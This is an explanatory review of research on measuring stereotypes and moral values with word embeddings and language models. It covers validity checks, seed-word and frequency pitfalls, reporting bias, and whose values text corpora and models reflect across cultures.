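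It is also unclear whether the test specifically measures *implicit* associations. Writers state some prejudices openly and reveal others without meaning to, and *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the score mixes the two. The test is still popular. For example, *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* uses it to compare Wikipedia in 82 languages.

### Stereotypes over time

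Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also scored 50 occupations by how strongly the embedding associated their names with women. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job. It is therefore unclear whether embeddings reflect people's beliefs about the world or facts about it.

In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) averaged the vectors for words like "he" and "him", did the same for "she" and "her", and measured which average each occupation was closer to. The scores had a correlation of about 0.68 with the real percentage of women in each occupation. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.90, used a different embedding, formula and list of jobs, and the gap between the two results suggests how much such choices can matter.

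They then compared the embedding with people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was. These ratings matched the embedding better than the employment figures did. When the researchers used both to predict the embedding's scores, the ratings still helped but the employment figures no longer did. For occupations, at least, the embedding seems to reflect people's stereotypes more closely than actual employment.

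Some of the association may come from neither, because two words can share a sentence without describing the same person. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of schoolbooks, gives the example "he went to the doctor", in which the man is the patient. The study raises this as a problem for counting words that share a sentence, but it may also affect embeddings, which learn from the same sentences.

Garg and colleagues also used embeddings of American books and other texts from each decade of the twentieth century. They scored a long list of adjectives by how strongly each was associated with women in each decade, then correlated the scores for every pair of decades. The decades fell into two groups, divided sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, when the women's movement was at its height. Words for intelligence, such as "logical", became less associated with men over time, especially after the 1960s.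 The associations of words for appearance did not change significantly. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 and had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990, while "emotional" became more associated with women.

No surveys from 1910 exist to check these results against, but people rated how strongly they associated 230 adjectives with men or women in 1977 and again in 1990, and their ratings correlated significantly with the embeddings for those decades. The researchers caution against relying on the rank of any single word. For example, "hysterical" is still more strongly associated with women than "emotional" is in their Google News embedding.

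The study represented each ethnic group with 20 surnames, and the Asian names were mostly Chinese. In 1910 the adjectives most associated with Asian names, compared with white names, included "barbaric", "monstrous", "hateful" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". The adjectives changed most sharply in the 1960s, when a new law allowed more immigration from Asia, and again in the 1980s. The study leaves out Black Americans because their surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans for the method to distinguish the two groups.

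### The theory behind the method

All of this work assumes that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. The idea comes from structuralism, a school of linguistics that began with Ferdinand de Saussure. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". The work also assumes that a group's language reflects its culture, as anthropologists such as Claude Lévi-Strauss argued. If both assumptions hold, the distances between word embeddings trained on a group's writing should reveal something about how its members see the world.

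*Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021) distinguishes two versions of the assumption that a word's meaning is tied to its use. The weak version holds that meaning correlates with how people use the word, and the strong version holds that meaning is how people use it. The weak version is much easier to defend and is all that a social scientist needs. But the correlation can be high for one topic and low for another, so anyone who relies on the weak version has to check the scores against human judgments for each new topic.

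The strong version has trouble explaining what people learn without words. For example, someone can recognise a recession from a chart of share prices. The nearest words to "apple" include "pear" and "fruit" in a word2vec model trained only on text, but "bite" and "chew" in one also trained on sounds. Arseniev-Koehler replies that few people have experienced royalty or can touch anything "epistemic", so for abstract words we may depend on language almost as much as the model does. Moral words are probably somewhere in between, since children learn "unfair" partly from hearing adults talk and partly from getting less than others.

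Structuralists also treat a language as a coherent system that everyone shares. Word2vec builds in this assumption by giving each word one vector, so the vector for "depression" blends an illness with an economic slump. Large language models avoid most of this blending, but their vectors still depend on who wrote the training text, and different groups can use the same word differently. Kozlowski and colleagues limit their conclusions to the "literary public" whose books Google scanned. They add that writers may emphasize or hide an association to suit their purpose, and that people never write down some of what they know.

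A third structuralist habit is to study a language at a single moment, ignoring how it changes. Researchers can track change by training a separate embedding for each period, but each one needs a great deal of text. The method works for decades of American books, but it may be useless for studying a small community or a change of attitude that took six months.

### Association and moral evaluation

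Durrheim and colleagues distinguish stereotypes, which associate a group with a trait, from prejudice, which associates the group with good or bad. Most of the results above are about traits. An embedding in which "nurse" is closer to female words than to male ones shows that people associate nursing with women, but not whether they think it *should* be women's work.

The association test measures a kind of evaluation when it uses pleasant and unpleasant words. But its unpleasant words include "cancer", "poverty" and "accident" as well as "murder", and its pleasant words include "diamond" and "vacation" as well as "honest". A low score could therefore mean that people condemn something, fear it or feel sorry for those who have it. Garg and colleagues come closer to measuring moral judgment with their ethnic adjectives, since "cruel" and "barbaric" are moral criticisms, but they did not build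 a scale of approval.

Of the three studies, only that of Kozlowski and colleagues measured moral evaluation on a separate scale. Their good–bad scale covers quality in general, with seed words such as "superb" and "terrible", and "superior" and "inferior", so it would also distinguish a good knife from a bad one. Their kind–cruel scale is specifically moral, with seeds such as "humane" and "inhumane". The morality direction in their study of class is the most explicit, with pairs like "honest" and "dishonest" and "virtuous" and "sinful", but neither of their surveys asked anyone to rate how moral or immoral things are. The best direct evidence from these studies that an embedding can measure moral judgements is therefore a single correlation with the ratings of 30 students in the 1950s.

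Arseniev-Koehler also points out that measuring morality along a line limits what researchers can find, because a word that scores as more good must score as less evil. In practice, a word can be strongly associated with both. Suppose half the writers in a corpus call revolution a noble cause and the other half call it a crime. If "revolution" has a cosine of 0.5 with the good words and 0.5 with the evil ones, its association score is 0, because the score is the difference between the two cosines. "Gravel", with a cosine of 0.05 with each, also scores 0. Researchers could tell the two words apart by reporting the cosines separately. Morality may also need more than one line, since Arseniev-Koehler suggests that people might describe it with several oppositions, such as care and harm or sanctity and degradation. A word could easily be at the good end of one and the bad end of another.

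## When do embedding measures agree with what people say?

Psychologists can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they have to show that a test measures what they intend it to. Researchers who measure culture from text have the same problem, and an intuitive choice of words can fail. For example, several studies have treated "we" as a sign of a collectivist culture and "I" as a sign of an individualist one. *Can we use people's words to test for psychological differences?* tested this idea on Chinese social media. Most of the word categories matched established markers of collectivism, such as three-generation households and low divorce rates, but "I" versus "we" did not.

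### Four kinds of validity

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept researchers want to measure. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (Fang, Nguyen and Oberski, 2022) applies four kinds of construct validity to embeddings. To see how they differ, suppose a researcher scores actions for moral approval by projecting their vectors onto a direction that runs from "cruel" to "kind".

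Content validity means that a measure covers all the relevant parts of a concept. A language test without a listening exercise lacks it. The moral score might lack it too, since a direction built from "cruel" and "kind" may correctly score beating a dog but not cheating on a tax return or spitting on a grave.

Convergent validity means agreement with other measures of the same concept or a closely related one. If people rate a hundred actions from very wrong to very right, an embedding measure of wrongness should rank those actions in roughly the same order.

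Discriminant validity means that a measure does not agree with measures of different concepts. A moral score should be much lower for theft than for toothache. If it isn't, the score may be measuring how unpleasant things are, and the convergent test alone might not reveal this.

A measure has predictive validity if it predicts what it should. For example, the moral score might predict people's answers to a new survey question, or how towns vote in a referendum on assisted dying.

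Fang and colleagues tested vectors for whole survey questions. They wrote 5,436 questions and checked, for instance, whether a question about health services had a vector closer to the same question about medical services than to one about religious services. Three models designed to represent sentences got at least 95% of these comparisons right. Averages of GloVe or fastText word vectors did not pass consistently, and neither did the original BERT. But a simple classifier could identify the related topic from the GloVe vectors 91% of the time, compared with 44% for random vectors of the same size. The GloVe vectors seem to have contained information that was missed when they were compared by cosine similarity.

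Another result is more worrying for measuring values, which requires separating what people think others should do from what they want themselves. The questions came in 13 kinds, including norms ("Do you think women should have children?") and preferences ("Are you for or against universal healthcare?"). A classifier that had to tell these kinds apart on unfamiliar topics did no better with any of the embeddings than with random vectors. The test was hard, and the researchers suggest that the categories may be too abstract for these models.

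To test predictive validity, the researchers used the answers of 2,204 people in the UK to 94 questions from the European Social Survey. They predicted each person's answers to questions the prediction program had not been trained on, using the person's background and the vector for the question. The best embedding's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the real answers, compared with 0.19 for guessing each person's average answer. Random vectors reached 0.34, so about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing the average had nothing to do with what the embedding had learned about meaning.

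### Beliefs about 57 kinds of people

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, ran a much broader comparison with surveys. They recruited 247 people on a crowdsourcing website to rate 57 identities, such as judge, thug, toddler and Republican, on 17 dimensions. Each person rated four identities, so about 15 people rated each one. They used sliders to say how good or bad, powerful or powerless, active or inactive, old or young, and male or female people with that identity are. They also estimated what percentage of those people belong to each of five racial or ethnic groups, and said how strongly the identity made them think of each of seven institutions, such as medicine and the family.

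The researchers then tried to recover the average answers from 12 embedding models. They varied the seed words, used scoring formulas from five earlier studies, and repeated the analysis on three older survey datasets. Across all these combinations, the average correlation between embeddings and surveys was 0.32.

This average includes some poor combinations, so a careful researcher could expect to do better. But the best combination is hard to predict, because nine of the 12 models gave the best result for at least one dimension. The choice of model could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, with the smaller models generally doing worse. The scoring formula made little difference. Seed words usually made little difference too, but for gender, using the same words as the survey lowered the correlation by about 0.5 compared with using "he" and "she".

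Agreement between embeddings and surveys depended more on what the researchers measured than on how they measured it. Embeddings matched the surveys well for gender and for associations with medicine and the family, but badly for age and most of the racial categories. The match for the scale from bad to good, the closest to moral approval, was in between. Joseph and Morgan point to a similar gap in the work of Garg and colleagues, whose embedding scores correlated with surveys at 0.65 for beliefs about gender but only 0.15 for beliefs about ethnicity.

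Embeddings measure some dimensions more accurately than others, mostly because of how far apart the identities are in the survey. The variance of the average ratings across identities had a correlation of 0.91 with how accurately embeddings measured a dimension. This variance does not measure how much the respondents disagreed with one another. People put "brother" and "sister" far apart on gender, so an embedding can make sizeable errors and still get the order right. If people give nearly the same estimate of how many dentists, bankers and coaches are Asian, small errors are enough to change the order.

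A correlation therefore depends partly on the list of things being scored. Joseph and Morgan note that a list of strongly racialised identities with no clear gender might make race look easy to measure and gender look hard.

Another 402 people answered questions such as whether a mother is most likely to be an adult, a sister, a son or a lady. The dimensions with the most variance also best explained these answers, with a correlation of 0.86. So embeddings seem to best record the distinctions people rely on most when they sort each other into types.

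### Easy cases and disputed ones

Joseph and Morgan also checked individual beliefs, such as how old a boy is. They listed the identities that people had rated as clearly younger or clearly older than a boy, and counted how many the embedding placed on the correct side. On average, it placed 74.9% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure makes the embedding look somewhat more accurate than it is, because it leaves out pairs that people rated too similarly to rank and uses the best method for each dimension, which the researchers could identify only because they already had the survey answers.

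Accuracy was almost perfect for identities at the extremes of a dimension and varied widely near the middle. For example, respondents thought that 47% of criminals and 42% of thugs are Black, the two highest estimates for any identity, and the embedding ranked both perfectly. It did badly on "liberal", and the researchers don't know why. People usually agree about identities with extreme averages, since an average can only be at the end of a scale if everybody chooses that end. Joseph and Morgan conclude that embeddings accurately capture extreme and widely shared beliefs but are unreliable for neutral or disputed ones.

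This pattern is awkward for value learning because an AI most needs evidence about cases where the answer isn't obvious, such as whether a care robot should keep reminding a confused patient that her husband is dead. It hardly needs an embedding to find out that people condemn torture. We should trust an embedding least in the unclear cases, although the study was about kinds of people rather than actions, so the pattern may not be exactly the same for moral judgements.

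A high overall correlation can hide the problem. Suppose a researcher tests a moral score on 50 atrocities and 50 acts of kindness. People's ratings average -1 for the atrocities and 1 for the kindnesses, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. The embedding's scores have the same averages and spread, but their order within each group is random. The covariance between the two sets of scores is 1, and each has a variance of 1 + 0.2² = 1.04, so the correlation is

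1 / 1.04 ≈ 0.96

This looks like an excellent result, although the embedding has learned only to tell atrocities from kindnesses.

Average ratings also hide disagreement, as the single score for "revolution" did. Even if an embedding matched the averages perfectly, an AI could not use it to identify which cases people dispute.

Surveys may be the wrong standard for judging embeddings. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) treat the similarity of two vectors as a proxy for how strongly people associate two concepts, and connect it with implicit attitudes, which may differ from the opinions people state in a survey. Researchers therefore also have to compare embeddings with measures of implicit attitudes.

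### Rare words look bad

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, made such a comparison. They collected tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and trained a shared embedding on a sample from all of them. For each area, they then continued the training on 500,000 local tweets and applied the Word Embedding Association Test, using typically Black and typically white names with pleasant and unpleasant words. Finally, they compared the scores with five other measures of racial attitudes or segregation in the same areas.

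| Measure in the same area | No controls | Usual controls | Control for name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Self-reported bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | -0.19 | -0.10 | -0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | -0.23 | -0.18 | -0.08 |
| Residential segregation | -0.19 | -0.12 | -0.12 |

All the associations in the first two columns are statistically significant. A researcher who stopped after adding the usual controls, which include poverty, education and population, might well have published the link with implicit bias as a success. But the negative numbers were a warning, because they mean that areas with more anti-Black Twitter scores had *less* racial resentment and segregation.

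The last column controls for how often Black names appear in an area's tweets relative to white names. With this control, none of the associations is significant, although the one with segregation is no smaller than with the usual controls. van Loon and colleagues explain that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that embeddings tend to put words near others of similar frequency. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare in tweets, so they end up near unpleasant words regardless of what local people think.

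A moral score could be wrong about unfamiliar practices in the same way. Few people write about polyandry, the marriage of one woman to several men. If the word's vector were close to those of negative words only because the word is rare, a researcher would record disapproval that nobody had expressed.

The frequency of the seed words matters too. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove this for the association test, assuming that an embedding reproduces the statistics of its corpus perfectly. Suppose the corpus connects "door" equally with "male" and "female", so that

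*door* · *male* = *door* · *female* = 6

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and the length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is. If "door" has a dot product of 6 with both "male" and "female", and the lengths are 3 for "door", 4 for "male" and 5 for "female", the cosines are 6/12 = 0.5 and 6/15 = 0.4. The test then gives "door" a male association of 0.1, although the corpus contains no such association.

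Words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most texts, so this error often goes unnoticed in studies of gender. There is less reason to expect pleasant and unpleasant words, or words for virtues and vices, to be equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose projecting words onto the difference between the seed vectors without first dividing each seed vector by its length.

### The choice of seed words

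Ethayarajh and colleagues also show how easily a researcher could get a desired result by choosing the seed words. "Door" comes out as more male than "curtain" when the seeds are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Both results are highly significant according to the test.

The result of an embedding measure can depend on the seed words, even when researchers choose them in good faith. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists of seed words from 18 well-known papers. In one demonstration, they imagined a scholar asking whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They took six published lists of words for women and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words, in reviews of romance novels and in reviews of history and biography. The lists gave similar results for romance but very different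 ones for history and biography. Some showed a large gap between the genres and others showed no significant gap, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which paper the list came from.

Some word lists contain the prejudice that researchers want to measure. One list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work includes "mom". A list of immoral words that included "illegal" would have a similar fault, since squatters and draft dodgers would score badly partly because the researcher had counted illegality as immoral.

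Even the pairing of the seed words can matter. A common method looks for a single direction that accounts for most of the differences between paired words. Antoniak and Mimno found a clear direction in *New York Times* articles when they paired "man" with "woman" and "he" with "she", but not when they shuffled the pairs. For words about social class, shuffling produced a direction that accounted for more of the differences than the original pairs did. A direction can therefore account for much of the difference between paired words without being the one the researcher intended.

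This seems to conflict with Joseph and Morgan's finding that seed words usually matter little. But they looked at average effects, mostly in embeddings trained on billions of words, whereas Antoniak and Mimno used much smaller collections, like those a historian might study. Even in Joseph and Morgan's results, one reasonable set of gender words did terribly, so a researcher can't tell whether a particular list is reliable without trying others.

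Seven of the 18 papers reused seed lists from earlier work. Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where a list came from, comparing it with alternatives, and publishing every word with the reasons for including it.

### Differences between training runs

An embedding starts from random numbers, so training twice on the same text produces different vectors. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 embeddings from different random starts for each combination of three text collections and two training methods. Most words got fairly consistent gender scores. On Wikipedia text, about one in 10,000 common words had poor reliability, compared with about one in 1,000 in the full vocabulary, which includes many rare words.

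Scores were less consistent across scoring rules than across random starts. Du and colleagues compared three rules, including the difference between cosines and a count of how many of a word's nearest neighbours are masculine or feminine. The three sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with one another, but consistency was low for most words by a stricter standard that also requires scores to agree in size.

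Researchers also checked whether words meant to represent one concept give consistent scores. Eight words for mathematics did so in a Reddit forum about science, but not always in one about history. A list of words for honesty or loyalty may similarly give consistent scores in one corpus but not in another, so researchers need to repeat this check whenever they change the text.

### An experiment with readers

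Surveys are a poor standard for what a text conveys, because newspapers can portray a group quite differently from how the public sees it. Asking readers instead is impractical, because an embedding score describes a whole corpus and nobody can read 700,000 news articles and report the stereotypes in them.

An earlier study used a GloVe embedding of German news to measure whether reporting associated ethnic and religious groups with fear or admiration. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* (Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2025, *Computational Communication Research*) tested that measure on Italians, whom the news portrayed in a fairly balanced way.

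The researchers first collected pairs of sentences that connect Italians to an emotion indirectly. For admiration, one sentence might mention an Italian actor and another, from a different article, might praise an actor's admirable performance. For fear, one sentence might describe an Italian politician blaming the government for an escalation, and another might describe a mayor elsewhere who fears an escalation of violence. The corpus had too few suitable fear sentences about Italians, so the researchers took some about Spaniards and changed the nationality. The final set had 347 pairs for each emotion and 347 for a control group with neither.

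They then removed all existing mentions of Italians from the corpus, added one of the three sets of sentences, and trained a new embedding. With so few mentions the scores were unstable, so they repeated the training 100 times for each set. The median scores were in the expected order, with the control set between admiration and fear, though closer to admiration.

Finally, 1,937 people each read 50 sentences from one of the sets and rated how positively the sentences portrayed Italians, and how much admiration and fear they expressed. Readers found the portrayal most negative in the fear set and most positive in the admiration set. The choice of set explained about 20% of the variation in ratings of positivity, 21% for admiration and 16% for fear. The researchers had planned for an effect of only 2%.

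Contrary to one prediction, people who read the admiration set did not perceive less fear than those who read the control set. The embedding measure puts fear and admiration at opposite ends of one line, so this result supports Arseniev-Koehler's objection to such lines.

The experiment is good evidence that this measure picks up something readers notice. However, readers of the emotional sets also saw sentences that openly expressed fear or admiration about other things, so the general mood may have affected their ratings of Italians. The test covered one group and three levels of association, which isn't enough to show whether a score twice as large means twice as strong an impression. The readers in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* were also unusually well educated, and Italian immigrants might have read the same sentences differently. Above all, the readers were asked what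 the sentences conveyed, not what they themselves thought of Italians. The result supports using embeddings to measure how people write, but provides little evidence about what they value.

### Checks for a values measurement

Anyone who offers a number from a model as a measurement of people's values should be able to answer these questions:

1. **Stability:** Does the score stay about the same after retraining, or with a different sample of text?
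2. **Choices:** Do other reasonable seed words and scoring rules lead to the same conclusion?
3. **Frequency:** Does the result survive a control for how common the words are?
4. **Coverage:** Does the score work for different parts of morality, such as fairness and loyalty as well as cruelty?
5. **Agreement:** Does it match what the relevant people say when researchers ask them about the same thing, whether that is their own view or what they think others approve of?
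6. **Separation:** Can it tell disapproval from unpleasantness, illegality and low status?
7. **Hard cases:** How accurate is it for neutral and disputed cases alone, and can it tell indifference from disagreement?
8. **Prediction:** Does it predict judgements about new cases better than a simple baseline, such as random vectors?

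## Whose values does a body of text record?

Before a model can learn from a text, someone has to write it and choose what to mention, someone has to publish and keep it, and a developer has to leave it in the training data. Different people and opinions drop out at each step. A measure of values taken from the model can therefore agree well with what Americans say about right and wrong and still reveal almost nothing about Ethiopians' values.

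### Who writes

People who can't write leave no text, and people without internet access leave little that a developer can easily collect. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people, almost half the world's population, are offline. In a country where many older villagers can't read, a corpus may make the country's attitudes to divorce look closer to those of young people in the cities than they are.

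A body of text gives more weight to people who write more. It contains every post, so someone who posts fifty times a day has fifty times the influence of someone who posts once a day, whereas a survey counts each respondent once.

### What people bother to mention

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use "reporting bias" to mean the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They looked up how often words and phrases appeared in about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006.

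| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

These counts do not reflect how often things happen. The text mentioned murders more often than hugs, and described people as late 15 times as often as on time. It also mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes and about 101,000 motorcycle crashes.

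Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons. Writers leave out what readers already know or can work out, so they say when a man has one leg but not when he has two. They also write about what they and their readers care about, so a report on a forest fire gives the number of people killed but rarely the number of chipmunks.

People also write more about moral behavior when it is unusual. Nearly all parents feed their children every day and hardly anyone writes about it, while a father who starves his child makes national news. People also write about murder more than hugging, though they don't prefer murder. How often an act appears in text is therefore a poor guide to how often people do it or whether they approve of it.

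Embeddings avoid the crudest version of this mistake because they depend on the words around "murdered" as well as on how often it appears. But reporting bias also affects which opinions people write down. Suppose 90 in every 100 people see nothing wrong with eating meat and 10 think it is immoral. Few of the 90 feel a need to defend their view, so perhaps one in a hundred of them ever writes about the ethics of eating meat, compared with half of the objectors. For every 100 people, that makes 0.9 writers who defend eating meat and 5 who condemn it, so about 85% of the people writing on the subject condemn something that 90% of the population accepts. Recipes would also mention meat, but they would put it near words like "delicious", which don't express a moral judgment.

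The most widely shared norms may be the hardest to find, because nobody needs to state them. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for sentences that reveal what the writer took for granted. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. "He found a wallet, but he kept the money" might reveal a norm in the same way, although it could imply only that most people hand wallets in.

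Language models inherit some of this bias, which *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites as part of the reason they have difficulty telling likely events from unlikely ones. Larger models seem less affected. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that models such as GPT-3 came much closer than smaller ones to people's judgements of the typical colours of objects. Large models can evidently infer some things that people rarely say. But the opinions of people who never write about meat may leave far fewer indirect traces in text than the colour of a banana does.

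### What survives

The AI project Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in its database from that time were. Historical corpora also overrepresent prominent people. A duchess's letters are more likely to survive than her cook's, and a publisher is more likely to print them.

Modern collections have their own gaps. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections of training text for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use. Their classifier found it in at most 0.18% of the documents in any collection, in 0.007% of those in RedPajama, and in 0.0009% of those in a collection that keeps mainly educational pages. These figures may be too high, because native speakers who checked a sample from one of the collections found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts the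 classifier had picked out. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the genuine-looking examples were song lyrics or posts by companies' social media accounts.

Developers also filter web pages for quality, often with a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and news as examples of good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that one such filter favours writers from cities and from areas with better education and more expensive homes. *AboutMe* (2024) used websites' "about" pages to identify who had written the sites, and found that filters remove writing by people in some occupations more often than others, and can discard English pages from countries where English is not the main language. Most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American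 Language.

These results show whose language filtering removes, but not how much filtering changes the moral attitudes in a corpus. Speakers of the same dialect can hold different values, and many Black Americans write mostly in mainstream English. A researcher could measure the change by building the same moral direction from the corpus before and after filtering and comparing the scores.

### Tweets from 143 countries

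Some differences between countries still show up in embeddings. For *Gender Gaps Correlate with Gender Bias in Social Media Word Embeddings* (2020), Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues trained a separate embedding on English tweets from each of 143 countries. In each, they built a direction from male to female words and projected words about politics, childcare and other themes onto it. Women held more seats in parliament in countries where political words leaned more female (correlation about 0.54). The researchers also had World Values Survey answers for 55 of the countries. Where words for childcare and community leaned more female, more people agreed that men are better suited to business and politics.

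For each comparison, the method could select the best-fitting words from each theme, which tends to inflate correlations. Lists of random words did much worse, so this selection probably doesn't explain the whole result. But the link with seats in parliament may have little to do with values, because a country with more female politicians will produce more tweets about them. In a similar analysis of American states, words such as "scary" and "dangerous" were more closely associated with women where women earned less relative to men. The researchers couldn't tell whether the tweets described women as dangerous or as being in danger.

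People who tweet in English from a country where most people speak another language are also an unusual group. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they missed anyone who didn't want to use Twitter, or who lacked the technology or the English to do so.

### One moral direction in five languages

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues took a later version of the method that scored stealing at -0.6 and translated its seed sentences from English into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They then built a moral direction for each language, both in a single multilingual model and in separate models each trained on one language.

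In every language, the scores correlated well with people's ratings (between 0.74 and 0.86). But the test items weren't designed to detect cultural differences, and none of the ratings came specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. A model can do well on such items if it has learned only what most people everywhere condemn.

A harder test used a questionnaire about five moral concerns, including fairness, loyalty and purity, that people in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China had already answered. None of the models reproduced the average pattern of answers in any of these countries, and the models' differences between languages did not match the differences between countries. The human answers were an imperfect standard because most came from highly educated, left-leaning university samples. The researchers also had to reword some questions because the models handled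 negation badly.

Many differences between languages turned out to be mistakes. The multilingual model scored "pure poison" at -0.69 in English but its German translation, "Pures Gift", at 0.65, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word for a present. Czech sentences containing the word for "murderer" also scored well. A researcher who saw only the numbers might have mistaken these errors for differences in values.

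Agreement between languages can be just as misleading. Another version of the model was trained on matching sentences in different languages, which pushes translations towards the same vector. Its scores correlated more strongly across the five languages than any model's scores correlated with people's ratings. Hämmerl and colleagues think this training essentially erased cultural differences from the model. Language is also a rough stand-in for culture, since people in both Morocco and Iraq write in Arabic.

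More recent evidence from models' answers supports this. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a multilingual model's moral judgements varied with the language of the question, but that this variation did not reproduce the moral differences between nations recorded in surveys.

### Countries inside newer models

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, looked for cultural differences in the activations of three recent open models. They wrote thousands of everyday scenarios set in 75 countries, such as a guest handing a wrapped present to the host of a birthday party in Indonesia. For each country *k*, they averaged the activations just before the model began its answer, then subtracted the average for all 75 countries:

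*v*ₖ = *h*ₖ − (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₇₅) / 75

The subtraction leaves only what distinguishes one country from the others. The distance between two countries is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. For the 43 countries with survey data, the researchers compared these distances with the differences between the countries' average answers to the World Values Survey.

| Model | Correlation with the survey | After removing the effect of geography |
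|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Neighbouring countries tend to have similar values, and geographic distance alone correlates with the survey at 0.25. The correlations for Llama and Gemma were only slightly higher. Some agreement remained after the researchers removed the effect of geography, though, so the activations contain information about values that location doesn't explain.

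The three models agreed with one another (0.70 to 0.86) much more closely than with the survey. Arif and colleagues think this is probably because all three learned from similar descriptions of countries. A vector for Pakistan may reflect what foreign journalists and travel guides say about the country more than what Pakistanis themselves wrote, in which case it records the country's reputation.

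Naming the United States changed the models' activations less than naming any other country did, which suggests that the models defaulted to an American setting when no country was named.

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tested whether they could adjust cultural values in three open models by steering along the two main dimensions of the World Values Survey. Moving a model along one dimension also moved it along the other, much as the two are correlated in the human data. A model that has learned the usual combination of values may therefore misrepresent a society whose combination is unusual.

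### Which people do models' answers resemble?

Atari and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers tended to resemble those of its people (a correlation of -0.70). *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) also found that five GPT models gave answers similar to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

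These results fit the list of who writes most, but they don't prove that the training text caused them, because post-training also affects a model's answers.

The values of newer models may not resemble those of any country. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They scored the models' answers and those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on the same ten scales of basic values, such as power, tradition and benevolence. Most models were further from their closest country than the two most different countries were from each other.

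The researchers also sorted the human respondents into five types. Most of the leading commercial models, including GPT-5, were closest to the rarest type, which makes up 10.5% of people and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. None of the 21 models they reported in detail was closest to the most common type, which makes up 37.1% of people. Eleven of the 21 also gave less varied answers than the people of any country did.

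That last comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it appears. It sets variation among different people in a country against variation in one model's repeated answers, and one person interviewed 150,000 times would also vary less than a country. The models also answered in 625 invented situations, whereas the people took an ordinary survey. The study is good evidence that a model's usual answers can't substitute for a population's, but the model might still represent minority views internally without expressing them.

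### What an average hides

A model can match a population's average almost perfectly without reflecting its minorities at all. Suppose 80% of people rate a long list of actions one way, *a*, and the other 20% rate them in a completely unrelated way, *b*. If both sets of ratings have a variance of 1, the average rating is 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*. A model that reproduces only the majority's ratings then correlates with the average at

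0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.97

The model's correlation with the minority is zero. If the minority instead disagrees with the majority about everything, so that *b* = −*a*, the average becomes 0.6*a* and the model's correlation with that average is 1. The researcher would see no sign that a fifth of the population holds the opposite view.

People's moral views divide into groups. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people sort 140 moral statements from most to least important and found three viewpoints. Twenty-two people fit best with a viewpoint that stressed empathy and protection, eight with one about civic decency, and five with one about liberty and accountability. An average over all 35 would mostly reflect the first group. When 12 models sorted the same statements, they sometimes agreed well with people overall but poorly on particular kinds of value.

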